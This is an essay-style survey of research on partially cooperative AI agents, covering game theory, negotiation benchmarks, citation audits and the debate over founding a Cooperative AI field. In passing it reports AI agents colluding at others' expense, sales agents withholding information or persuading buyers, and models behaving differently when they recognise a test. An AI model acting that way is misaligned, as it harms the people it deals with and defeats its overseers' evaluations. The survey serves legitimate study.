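# Shared Benchmarks, Terms and Organisation for Research on Partially Cooperative AI Agents

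## What partial cooperation between agents means

A partially cooperative agent pursues joint benefit only to a degree, because its goals only partly overlap with those of the people or machines it deals with. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, such as a person, a company or software. For example, a landlord and a tenant both want to sign a lease but disagree about the rent. Two delivery robots from rival firms both need the lift to keep running, but both need to use it at the same time. Research on such cases draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A growing part of that research concerns artificial intelligence (AI) systems that bargain, sell, hire or play games with people and one another.

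### From common interest to pure conflict

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges situations by how far the parties' payoffs, the numbers for how good an outcome is for each party, rise and fall together. At one end is common interest, where whatever is better for one party is better for all, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs. At the other end is pure conflict, as in chess, where anything that helps White hurts Black. Situations in between have mixed motives, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a page from an introductory course, gives the example of people who fish the same lake to feed their families. They all want the stock to last, but each would also like a bigger catch.

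The middle of the range, between pure conflict and pure common interest, is very large. In the simplest games, two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games of this kind contain some common interest. Adding a third player almost always ends pure conflict, because two of the three can gain by combining against the other. Counting possible games doesn't show how often each kind occurs in real life. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is also rare in the real world, but they offer no count.

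Small changes in incentives can move the same people along the range from shared to opposed interests. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a football team as an example. If all the players care only about winning, they need only find the best plan and carry it out, and a player will pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If the club then pays a bonus to whoever scores, the players still want to win, but their motives are mixed, and a striker may shoot when a pass would have been better. If the opposing manager then secretly offers a far larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, each player has a financial incentive to work directly against the team, even if everybody knows how to win.

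### The prisoner's dilemma

As a numerical example of this kind of trap, suppose that only two families fish the lake. Each decides for the season whether to hold back, which game theorists call cooperating, or to take all it can, which they call defecting. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both take all they can, they thin out the stock and earn 1 each. If only one holds back, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. The first number in each cell below is what the first family earns.

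| | Second family cooperates | Second family defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First family cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First family defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first family earns more by defecting whatever the second family does: 5 instead of 3 if the second cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. The second family faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

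An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here, since a family that switched to holding back would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since a family that switched to defecting would rise from 3 to 5. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the parties, and the only one in this table has the smallest total, 2 out of a possible 6.

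A social dilemma is a mixed-motive situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on artificial learners in such situations, separates two reasons for defecting. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (5 minus 3 in the table), and fear is the loss avoided by not being exploited (1 minus 0). Baumann counts a game as a social dilemma if either reason is present, so his definition is wider than the one just given. It includes Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve (greed without fear), and the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can bring down a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone (fear without greed).

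The difference affects which remedies work. In the stag hunt, a hunter who believes the other will go for the stag does best to go too, so a credible announcement is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement changes nothing, because each player does better by breaking it. A binding conditional commitment (I cooperate if and only if you do) can help, and so can repetition. Suppose one family plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first season and then copying the neighbour's previous move. Over ten seasons, a neighbour that always defects earns 5 in the first season and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. It would have earned 30 by always cooperating.

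Repetition works best when nobody knows which season is the last. If both families know, neither has a reason to hold back in that season, which removes the reason to hold back in the season before, and so on to the first. Repetition is one cooperation mechanism, a change to the rules of an interaction that makes cooperation in the agents' interest without changing their goals. Reputation systems and contracts are others.

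### Coordination and cooperation

Two friends have agreed to meet at the café by the station, but there are two cafés there and their phones are dead. Each would be equally happy in either café as long as the other is there, so their interests agree completely, yet if each picks at random they will miss each other half the time. When that happens, they have failed at coordination, which means fitting their actions together. Cooperation means acting to reach an outcome that benefits the parties jointly, and both friends are willing to do that. Agents can therefore have a cooperative disposition (willingness to seek joint benefit) without the cooperative capability (the skill to achieve it).

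Not knowing what the other party wants can do the same damage. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, one researcher prefers one of two problems and wants company on it, while a colleague will happily work on either as long as they work together. If the colleague doesn't know about the preference and guesses wrong, both lose. The first researcher would prevent this by stating the preference honestly, and neither has any reason to lie.

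In a version of the café story from the Cooperative AI Foundation, each friend prefers a different meeting place, though both would rather meet than not. Their motives are mixed, so talking no longer settles everything. A friend who says "I'm already at the north café" may be telling the truth, or may be trying to get the other to do the walking.

AI systems show a similar split. *EnactToM* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents must keep track of what their partners know. When the agents shared a goal, they usually failed because a useful fact never reached the right partner. When they also had private goals, they had to decide whether to share a fact, and some revealed their private goals so early that partners could block them. Greater conflict between agents' interests does not always make a task harder, since one model, Kimi-K2.5, scored higher on the mixed-motive tasks than on the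 fully cooperative ones.

Different failures also call for different repairs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination from conflict and from collusion, in which agents cooperate at others' expense. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared standards and conventions can reduce miscoordination, much as a rule about which side of the road to drive on does. Conflict and collusion are harder to fix on this account, because they arise when agents pursue their goals successfully. For example, a common message format would not stop two sellers' agents from fixing a price, and might make it easier.

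### Serving a user and dealing with others

Much work on AI safety concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its principal, the person it acts for, intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, in which a single principal's wishes take priority over the machine's goals. If alignment succeeds, the principal and the system have a pure common interest. A "horizontal" problem involves several principals with separate interests, all of which count.

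Aligning each agent with its principal (the vertical problem) does not ensure that the agents cooperate with each other (the horizontal problem). For example, suppose the owner of a used car would accept 8,000 dollars, a buyer would pay up to 9,000, and each sends a loyal AI assistant to negotiate. Any price between the two figures leaves both people better off. But each assistant serves its principal well by hiding that person's limit and holding out for a better price, and if both do this, they may lose the sale. One learning goal in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *What is Cooperative AI?* is to explain why alignment may not be enough when several agents interact.

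The Foundation's course covers the objection that developers could simply make all the assistants generous. Its answer is that there are clear financial incentives to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. This seems right to me, at least in the car example, because an assistant that discloses its owner's 9,000-dollar limit will probably make the owner pay more than necessary.

An AI system can also be properly aligned with someone other than the person it is dealing with, as an AI hiring manager is with the employer. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, built such a manager for an experiment comparing simulated job candidates with real ones. The manager and the candidate negotiate a salary between 100,000 and 120,000 dollars and a starting date between June 1 and August 1, and their interests only partly conflict. In one version,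 every 5,000 dollars of salary moves 1,500 points from one side to the other. The date matters more to the manager, who gains 2,400 points from a start in August rather than June, while the candidate loses only 800.

Suppose the manager and the candidate are about to settle on June 1 and 110,000 dollars, which gives the manager 3,000 points and the candidate 3,800. If they move to August 1 and 115,000 dollars, the manager gets 3,900 and the candidate 4,500. Both gain, so the candidate has good reason to work with the machine to find that trade. But the candidate also has good reason not to trust it on salary, because every point it wins there is one the candidate loses.

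In the other version of the negotiation, the date is worth as much to the candidate as to the manager, and the two scores always add up to 8,400, so no trade can help both sides. Cohen and colleagues call this version zero-sum but still count it as an "imperfectly cooperative" interaction. By the stricter definitions, the two sides are in pure conflict over the terms, and any interest they share is in reaching a deal at all.

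The conflict can be harder to see with a sales agent. In another scenario from the same experiment, an AI sales agent has private information about whether a product suits the customer and a motive to withhold it. Such motives arise in ordinary commerce. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) notes that shopping sites charge sellers a fee proportional to the price, so they earn more when customers choose more expensive versions. A customer shopping for headphones and the site both want a purchase, but they prefer different pairs.

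There is some evidence that this affects what people choose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which people selected sponsored e-books substantially more often when talking with a persuasive AI than when the books were promoted through conventional search placement. When the experimenters compared keeping the book with taking a dollar, they found no significant difference between the groups, so it remains unclear whether the AI's influence left readers worse off.

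One response is to separate the roles. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends that a general assistant stay neutral between brands and that merchants who want a sales agent deploy a separate one with a clearly disclosed commercial role. Disclosure tells customers whom they are dealing with, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

### Agents, training and tests

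Most recent systems in this research are language-model agents. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, and developers turn it into an agent by setting it up to take actions or negotiate towards a goal. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents as players in a game, with strategies, payoffs and information. They differ from other players in that their moves are mostly sentences, so the number of possible moves is practically unlimited.

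An older line of work uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share an environment and each tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Because the other agents are learning too, an action that used to earn a high reward may stop doing so. Du and colleagues add that the reward scheme can also cause problems. When a team shares one reward, it is hard to tell whose action earned it. Agents with separate rewards learn more easily, but may settle into a poor equilibrium like the one on the lake.

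Experiments with either sort of agent run in a test environment, software that supplies the world, the rules and the other players. An environment becomes a benchmark only when somebody fixes the tasks and scoring so that results from different systems are comparable. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) lists Hanabi, a card game, and Overcooked, a cooking game, among the well-known cooperative benchmarks, and says that mixed-motive settings have had less systematic coverage. Newer work has begun to cover them. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) puts language-model agents in scenarios where they can reach their own goals only by finding mutual gains, alongside characters who may be naively generous or stubborn. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) has one person and three AI players negotiate while fighting over territory on a map.

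### Overlapping terms and open questions

The terminology is inconsistent. Cohen and colleagues use "imperfectly cooperative" and "partially aligned" for the same scenarios. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of games for models that handle images as well as text, defines "mixed-motive" games as those where objectives are "partially aligned and partially divergent". These terms and "partially cooperative" overlap but are not quite interchangeable, since "mixed-motive" usually describes a situation and "partially cooperative" describes an agent in it. For example, a very generous agent can cooperate fully in a mixed-motive situation.

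Authors use "cooperation" differently. Du and colleagues use "coordination" when agents' goals agree and "cooperation" when conflict is possible, whereas *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines miscoordination as a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives are shared or aligned.

Researchers disagree about whether this calls for its own field, with common terms and tests and institutions to maintain them. Much depends on whether a measure of partial cooperation can mean the same thing in a salary negotiation as in a fishing game, and on whether existing benchmarks measure partial cooperation or only something that tends to accompany it. It is also unclear how far results from simulated people and artificial partners apply to real people, and what the shared tools and organisations have achieved so far.

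## The case for a distinct field with shared terms and tests

The fullest argument for a separate field comes from Dafoe and colleagues, who proposed in 2020 to call it Cooperative AI. It would cover AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Much of that research already existed in multi-agent systems, game theory, human-machine interaction and other areas, so they had to explain what a new field would add.

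### A field as a bet

Dafoe and colleagues reply that a field is "a bet about where productive conversations lie", not a box inside a larger box. It isn't very useful, for example, to say that biology is just applied chemistry. Cooperative AI is a bet that researchers could be having useful conversations about cooperation but aren't, because they lack a common aim, a unified theory and vocabulary, and deliberate links between communities.

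The field's common aim comes partly from its name. People who build translation tools, design auctions or train game-playing agents may all be working on cooperation without thinking of it that way. Dafoe and colleagues compare "Cooperative AI" to "safety" and "fairness", which are names for goals. "Multi-agent AI" and "strategic interaction" only describe a subject, and someone could work on either with no aim beyond winning at poker.

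A unified theory is possible only if problems of cooperation have something in common, and the 2020 paper supports the idea that they do with two very different examples. In the first, a driver wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room, but only if assured that the first will keep moving across and not stay in the lane. In the second, governments preparing for a pandemic would gain from agreeing to share supplies, but each knows that the others will be under great pressure to break the agreement in a crisis. Both deals can fail because nobody can credibly promise to keep them. Dafoe and colleagues call this the problem of commitment, and list commitment, understanding, communication and institutions as the main things cooperation requires.

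Separate groups of researchers study cooperation among people, among machines, and between people and machines, but what works in one setting can fail in another. Self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with human drivers who were even slightly assertive, such as those who inched forward at a junction. Biologists, economists and political scientists also study cooperation, and the new field would try to develop theory compatible with theirs.

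A distinct field would also spend less time on zero-sum games, and more on social dilemmas, than existing multi-agent research does. Unlike alignment research, it would take the agents' goals as given and study what agents with those goals can achieve together, so bargaining, trust and credible promises would be central.

One danger is that the field's name could come to cover every good quality of AI, since hardly anybody is against cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues warn that without a technically precise scope, the name may acquire "an amorphous cloud of meaning" that includes aligned, trustworthy and beneficial AI. Their own scope is improving joint welfare, which they consider a relatively well-defined problem for any given situation and set of agents.

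I think that is true in only some cases. In the salary negotiation described earlier, trading a later start for more pay gives both sides more points, so their joint welfare clearly rises. But if only the date moves, the manager gains more points than the candidate loses. The total is higher, but whether the two are jointly better off depends on how we weigh the manager's gain against the candidate's loss.

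The field's scope also includes collusion, since it improves the joint welfare of those who collude. Dafoe and colleagues recognise this and want the field to study it, along with the risk that agents learning to make credible promises may also learn to make credible threats. They hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that, all else equal, starting earlier is better, because much cooperation depends on inherited vocabularies, norms, protocols and institutions that can be hard to change. Suppose thousands of shopping and sales agents come to use a negotiation protocol that has no way to make a binding offer. Every firm might prefer a better protocol, but a firm that switched alone would have nobody to negotiate with. Dafoe and colleagues don't want AI developers to "unintentionally lock in sub-optimal equilibria"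 like this one. Their argument is a good reason to study the conventions of deployed systems early, but a weaker reason to settle researchers' own terms early, because a poor set of terms can get locked in too.

### A forerunner from the 1990s

Parts of this programme are much older. Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, argued that designers of interacting computer agents should borrow from game theory, physics, operations research, philosophy and the social sciences. The article, based on an award lecture in Montreal in 1995, sorted problems along five dimensions:

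- how cooperative the agents are
- whether their designers can agree on rules in advance
- how many agents there are
- whether people take part
- what communication and computation cost

On the first dimension, some agents share a goal and others are "self-motivated", meaning that each tries to maximise its own benefit. Self-motivated agents that join forces fall in between.

Dafoe and colleagues credit Kraus with arguing for research on mixed motives as well as on pure common interest. Many of the examples in Kraus's article fit that description, but its stated thesis is about borrowing methods, and the agents' degree of cooperation is only one of the five dimensions it considers.

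One example shows how much work the borrowing took. Several information servers, each with its own interests, have to agree on where to store new datasets. Kraus adapted a bargaining model by Ariel Rubinstein in which the parties take turns making offers and lose something with every delay. One server proposes an allocation, and each of the others accepts it, rejects it or walks out. If nobody walks out but somebody rejects the offer, the next server makes a new one. Kraus and her collaborators showed that the servers had simple, stable strategies that led to efficient agreements without delay, and proved that the results were better than those of the fixed allocation policy then in use.

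But game theorists usually assume that each player already has preferences, whereas the designer of an artificial agent has to supply them. Kraus's team had to build the servers' payoffs from storage costs, retrieval costs and distances. They also needed strategies that a machine could find quickly, a requirement that the game theory literature did not discuss.

When people took part and nobody could fix the rules in advance, Kraus turned to guides written for human negotiators. An agent called Diplomat played with humans in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances before the First World War. Its designers followed one such guide in separating the part that invented possible deals from the part that decided which ones to propose. Diplomat also looked for agreements that benefited both sides, because a neglected partner would be tempted to make a better deal elsewhere. Kraus reports that it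 played well in several test games and had an advantage over its human partners in negotiation.

Kraus did all this inside an existing field, distributed artificial intelligence. Other researchers knew the work, as Bar-Ilan University's catalogue lists 374 Scopus citations of *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*. Yet 23 years later, Dafoe and colleagues still thought machine learning researchers were focusing too much on games of pure conflict.

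### Evidence of neglect

Dafoe and colleagues checked this impression by counting citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about several agents into common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict. They then calculated each category's share of the citations to multi-agent work in papers from economics, machine learning, reinforcement learning and multi-agent research. Work on pure conflict received around 10 to 15 per cent of these citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers.

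So machine learning researchers devoted a several times larger share of their citations to pure conflict than researchers in neighbouring fields did. But the percentages don't measure how often anyone cited work on mixed motives, and even in machine learning at least 85 per cent of citations were to work on something other than pure conflict. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the keywords were a rough proxy. Citations are also an imperfect guide to what people work on, since a team building a bargaining agent may well cite a famous program that plays Go.

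In a newer count, *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) examined 522 prominent benchmarks to see how often they include the difficulties of working in an organisation, such as needing approval or dealing with colleagues who want different things. The benchmarks came from two industry indices, papers that major conferences had singled out, and the release documents of five AI companies. One of the study's six categories is incentive structure, which covers whether the parties' aims agree, partly diverge or conflict, and whether actions bring rewards or penalties.

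A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the paper on each benchmark (or a web page or similar source if there was no paper). It recorded whether the text only mentioned incentives, claimed them as part of the test, or reported a separate result about them. For a claim to count, another party in the task had to want a different outcome than the tested agent did, or the agent had to face consequences within the task, such as a budget that runs down. A customer who was only slow or unclear didn't qualify, and neither did the benchmark's own score. The model had to support each positive answer with a quotation, and the researchers discarded answers whose quotation they couldn't find in the text.

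By this standard, 44 of the 522 prominent benchmarks (8 per cent) included incentive structure. Barres and colleagues then applied the same procedure to 523 conference benchmarks whose titles and abstracts suggested an organisational setting or a game, and found incentive structure in 194 of them (37 per cent).

Benchmarks with conflicting aims or consequences exist, but they are much less common among the most prominent ones. Much of the gap comes from selection, since the researchers chose the second group because it was likely to contain such benchmarks, so 37 per cent isn't a target that prominent benchmarks ought to reach.

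Incentive structure is also a much wider category than mixed motives. The table shows how incentives entered the task in each group.

| How incentives enter the task | Prominent benchmarks | Organisational and game-based benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary or attacker | 12 | 25 |
| Budget or resources | 9 | 22 |
| User who wants what the agent should not give | 6 | 13 |
| Points in a game | 4 | 41 |
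| Opponent in a game | 3 | 48 |
| Negotiation counterpart | 3 | 23 |
| Other | 7 | 22 |
| **Total** | **44** | **194** |

The 8 per cent figure almost certainly overstates how many prominent benchmarks have mixed motives, because it includes cases where the agent faces a budget or an attacker who wants to steal data, and neither is a partner with overlapping interests. Negotiation is the clearest mixed-motive case in the table, and it accounts for 3 of the 522 prominent benchmarks and 23 of the 523 others. Some of the games probably have mixed motives too.

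The coding may contain errors. When Barres and colleagues repeated it for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94 per cent of the claims, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most of the answers are "no". Among the prominent benchmarks, only 235 of 3,132 possible claims (six for each benchmark) were positive, and two runs that each assigned that many positives at random would agree about 86 per cent of the time. Agreement between two runs of the same model also doesn't show that a human expert would have given the same answers.

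### The argument for common tests

Other researchers would begin with the tests. Suppose one laboratory builds an agent that always defects in the two-family fishing game, another builds one that plays tit-for-tat, and both laboratories want to know which does better over ten seasons.

| Tested agent | Own earnings with a partner that always cooperates | Own earnings with a tit-for-tat partner | Joint earnings with a partner that always cooperates |
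|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 50 | 14 | 50 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The defector scores higher if its partner always cooperates and the laboratories count only the agent's own earnings. Tit-for-tat scores higher if its partner also plays tit-for-tat, or if the laboratories count the two parties' combined earnings. If each laboratory chose its own partner and scoring method, both could report that their agent won, and other researchers would not know which agent to build on.

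*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* compares the problem to ordinary machine learning, where researchers train a system on one set of examples and grade it on another. It argues that current benchmarks mostly use either fixed partners or outright competition, and so miss cases where cooperation and self-interest both matter. The contest it describes used shared environments, background characters and scoring rules. Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then assessed their agents on held-back ones, so nobody could tailor an agent to a known partner. Teams submitted only the program around the language model, so a rich team couldn't win by paying for a stronger model.

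The contest followed an earlier one called Melting Pot, which tested reinforcement-learning agents with new partners. The organisers kept its separation between the environment and the characters in it. This is a small example of how shared tests are supposed to help researchers build on earlier work.

Researchers may also need to control the rewards that agents learn from. *Coopetition-Gym v1* argues that a study using a single kind of reward gives an incomplete picture of a mixed-motive environment. For example, agents trained only on their own earnings might rank differently if their partners' earnings also counted. The paper argues that pooling many studies that each used one kind of reward doesn't solve the problem, and that researchers have to vary the reward deliberately. It also recommends including several types of environment, such as ones about trust and ones about reciprocity,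 because using only one type will understate how much results vary.

Even comparable scores can mislead. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that researchers designed the existing negotiation simulations to study mixed motives, not to test systems. Because agents' behaviour can depend so much on context, results from a stylised game may not carry over to deployment. The paper also calls for care in interpreting measures of success such as Pareto optimality, which means that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the salary negotiation, a contract for 100,000 dollars starting on August 1 is Pareto optimal even though it gives the manager 8,400 points and the candidate nothing.

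### Terms first or tests first

The two approaches have a lot in common, and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote both the 2020 proposal and the contest paper. Dafoe and colleagues also want tests and training environments in which cooperative skill is necessary, learnable and measurable. But they put more weight on conversations that would produce a common aim and vocabulary. The contest's designers define cooperative intelligence by how they would measure it, as an agent's ability to achieve mutual gains across a wide range of environments and partners.

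A field that starts with tests still needs shared terms. To score an agent, the designers had to divide the strategies in each scenario into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. They relied on prior knowledge of what counts as cooperation. They said this let them avoid the problem of comparing one party's welfare with another's, which the change of date raised in the salary negotiation. That is a sensible way to run a contest, but they had to agree on what "cooperative" meant before they could score any agent.

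Still, I think starting with tests has a practical advantage. If the designers put a strategy in the wrong category, other people can run the scenario, look at what the agents did and object. A committee that agrees on definitions without testing any agents may never find out that one of its distinctions is useless.

### From neglect to a field

If researchers have neglected mixed motives, whether the subject needs its own field depends partly on why they neglected it.

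Dafoe and colleagues suggest that mixed-motive games have been neglected because two-player zero-sum games are unusually easy to work with, a reason that has little to do with vocabulary. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that guards against the worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find one efficiently. If there are several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one each player has in mind. Mixed-motive games don't generally offer these guarantees. If this is the main reason for the neglect, the remedy is better mathematics, which people can work on in existing fields. Work on pure conflict has also proved useful for mixed-motive games, where counterfactual regret minimisation, a method researchers developed for poker, later improved algorithms.

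The existing fields were also changing without a new field. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues wrote that multi-agent reinforcement learning seemed to be turning naturally towards games of common interest, and that work on mixed motives, such as alliances and tax policy, was growing too. In the benchmark audit, only 1 of the 49 prominent benchmarks from before 2023 included any of the six organisational conditions, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026, although part of the increase reflects how the indices select benchmarks.

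Barres and colleagues propose a different remedy. They also want a common vocabulary and more tests, but they take their vocabulary from organisation theory, which covers authority, information and timing as well as incentives. Their scheme might group a salary negotiation with the problem of getting a manager's signature, since both happen inside firms, while Dafoe and colleagues' scheme would group it with the fishing game. The evidence of neglect doesn't show which grouping is more useful.

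The case for a separate field would be stronger with examples of harm caused by the lack of one, such as two communities unknowingly solving the same bargaining problem because they used different names for it. Dafoe and colleagues show that the communities are separate, but they don't measure how much harm the separation does. They call their proposal a bet, and a small bet can be worth making on thin evidence. A workshop takes only a few days, but permanent institutions and fixed standards require a much larger commitment, so they need better evidence.

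The audit supports one part of that case. Many benchmarks with conflicting aims or consequences already exist, but few of them appear in the industry indices or in AI companies' release documents. One more benchmark would do little to change this. An organisation that many researchers trust might do more by choosing a few good tests and persuading companies to report the results. It could do that whether or not anybody regards cooperation as a separate field.

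## The case against standardising early

If AI companies all had to report the same few tests of cooperation, they would build agents to do well on those tests. This would help only if the tests rewarded the right things. Critics give several reasons to doubt that anyone yet knows how to write such tests, although most critics still want researchers to share some tools.

### High scores without understanding

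AI researchers had a similar argument around 1990, when there were many rival designs for software agents and no agreed way to compare them. NASA and DARPA, a US military research agency, funded a one-day workshop on common tests. Its programme included a session on standard robots, with the questions "Is standardization premature? Will it stifle creativity?" Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991), in *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*, report that the participants reached no consensus.

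In their note "Benchmarks Are Not Enough", Paul Cohen and Adele Howe worried that researchers who aim to do well on a benchmark treat unexpected behaviour as a bug and remove it, even though it can lead to new hypotheses. They wanted experiments to measure both how well an agent performs and what researchers think causes that performance, whereas a benchmark usually measures only the performance.

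Suppose an agent earns 30 over ten seasons of the two-family fishing game with a tit-for-tat partner. The agent may be playing tit-for-tat itself, or it may be cooperating unconditionally. Researchers can find out by switching to a partner that always defects, against which tit-for-tat earns 9 and unconditional cooperation earns nothing. If a benchmark never changes the partner, an agent that anyone could exploit gets the same score as one that can defend itself. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, similarly complained that contests between algorithms show which one is faster but not why.

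David Chapman argued in his workshop paper that no single test world could be an accurate benchmark. He disliked the random noise that designers add to simulations, because real-world unpredictability usually has patterns that sensible agents exploit. For example, a simulated trading partner might break one promise in ten at random, whereas a real one is more likely to break promises when short of money. A good negotiator watches for signs of money trouble, but an agent that had only met the random partner would have no reason to.

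In *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures* (AI Magazine, Vol. 14 No. 4, 1993), Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen debated what small test worlds can show. Pollack had helped to create one such world, Tileworld, where a simulated robot pushes tiles into holes on a grid that keeps changing. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes how both the robot and its world could be adjusted, so that a researcher could change one feature of the world at a time and see which way of making decisions worked best.

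Hanks replied that the agents in two Tileworld experiments were not significant progress in themselves, because their planning method worked only in such a simple world. The robot had at most four basic actions, complete and free information about its surroundings, and goals that all had the same form. Researchers therefore had to show that the results would help in designing a more interesting agent. In particular, they had to show that they could study some features of the world in isolation and learn lessons that still held once the simplifications were removed.

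The fishing game has the same problem. Each family always knows what the other did last season, so tit-for-tat punishes only real defections. On a real lake, a family might mistake a neighbour's lucky catch for cheating and retaliate. The neighbour would then retaliate too, and two families that both wanted to cooperate could spend years punishing each other. Lessons about retaliation from the game may not hold when families can misjudge each other's catch.

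Paul Cohen gives the best reply in *Ecological Validity* (1995), part of a textbook on experiments in AI. He argues that complexity doesn't rule out controlled experiments, because psychologists run them on people, who are also complicated. Researchers can treat most of the factors they don't control as noise and deal with them by random sampling. He accepts Hanks's point about relevance, but calls irrelevant results "a danger, not an inevitability". He thinks the best protection is to start from a question that other researchers also want to answer.

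Paul Cohen and David Hart had also built a test environment, Phoenix, which simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park and the bulldozers and helicopters that fought them. Researchers could script when a fire started or the wind changed, and by mid-1990 the team had run more than two thousand fire-fighting episodes. Hart and Cohen offered the software to other laboratories. Cohen was a leading critic of benchmarks, but he was happy to share an environment if people used it to find out why agents behaved as they did.

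Benchmarks have also helped machine learning a great deal. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts most of the criticisms of them, including that results often fail to transfer to the real world, but it also treats their success as an undeniable fact. It finds the scientific case for them much less clear. A field can apparently make progress by competing on benchmarks without a good explanation of why this works.

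That success gives cooperation researchers only limited reassurance, because a wrong label on a photograph is much easier to recognise than a wrong choice in a negotiation. The objection is strongest against fixing the partners and scoring too soon, and gives little reason to avoid sharing software that lets researchers vary both. Waiting also carries some risk, since a test can become standard without anybody choosing it. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* reports that planning researchers used Blocksworld, a toy world of blocks, for years, and that every new planning program had to "cut its teeth" on it.

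### Games that may be too simple

Some doubts about standard games come from people who want more research on cooperation. Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that another round of prisoner's dilemma experiments is unlikely to help. She accepts that such games have helped to illustrate how cooperation fails, but an agent that cooperates in one may not cooperate in the real world.

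The games leave out so much that it is hard to generalise from them. In more realistic scenarios, it is hard to tell whether an agent did well because it was cooperative or because it was good at reasoning. Language-model agents are also sensitive to how a researcher words the game, even when the payoffs stay the same. The prisoner's dilemma probably appears many times in their training data, so an agent may cooperate because it recognises the game.

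An agent may also be too bad at pursuing its goals for us to learn much from its choices. For example, a sales agent that accepts a very low offer because it has lost track of its owner's limit looks generous, but a more competent version might drive a hard bargain. Tilli warns that researchers could find such behaviour falsely reassuring. Her evidence that agents are poor strategists is a 2024 paper, and models have improved a lot since then, so this reason is probably weaker now.

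Her last reason may become more important as models improve. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a formal game looks very unlike the work agents normally do.

Tilli would instead study separate properties of agents. Researchers would find out how each property affects what happens when agents interact, then measure how much of it a given agent has. Her initial list of 27 properties, in five groups, came out of a 2025 workshop with experts from universities and industry.

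| Group | Properties to study |
|---|---|
| **Basic motives** | Whose interests or values the agent is aligned with; altruism; spite or a wish to be ahead of others; impartiality between partners; how much it discounts future rewards |
| **Understanding itself and others** | Modelling other agents; judging whom to trust; self-awareness; default assumptions about strangers |
| **Communication and commitments** | Sharing or protecting private information; credibility; keeping commitments; persuasion; coercion; deception |
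| **Norms** | Expecting reputation to matter; understanding norms; following them; punishing those who break them; proposing new institutions |
| **Strategy** | Pursuing goals; consistency; rational decision-making; finding equilibria; looking for changes that benefit someone and harm nobody; judging coalitions; resisting exploitation |

She doesn't claim that all these properties are desirable. Many can be either a capability or a tendency, so an agent may be able to deceive people without being inclined to.

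The discount on future rewards is a good example because we can calculate its effect. Suppose a family in the fishing game values earnings next season at a fraction d of the same earnings now, and multiplies by d again for each later season. Nobody knows which season is the last, and the neighbour cooperates until the family defects, then defects for ever. If the family always cooperates, its earnings are worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). If it defects, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later season, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when d is 0.5 or more.

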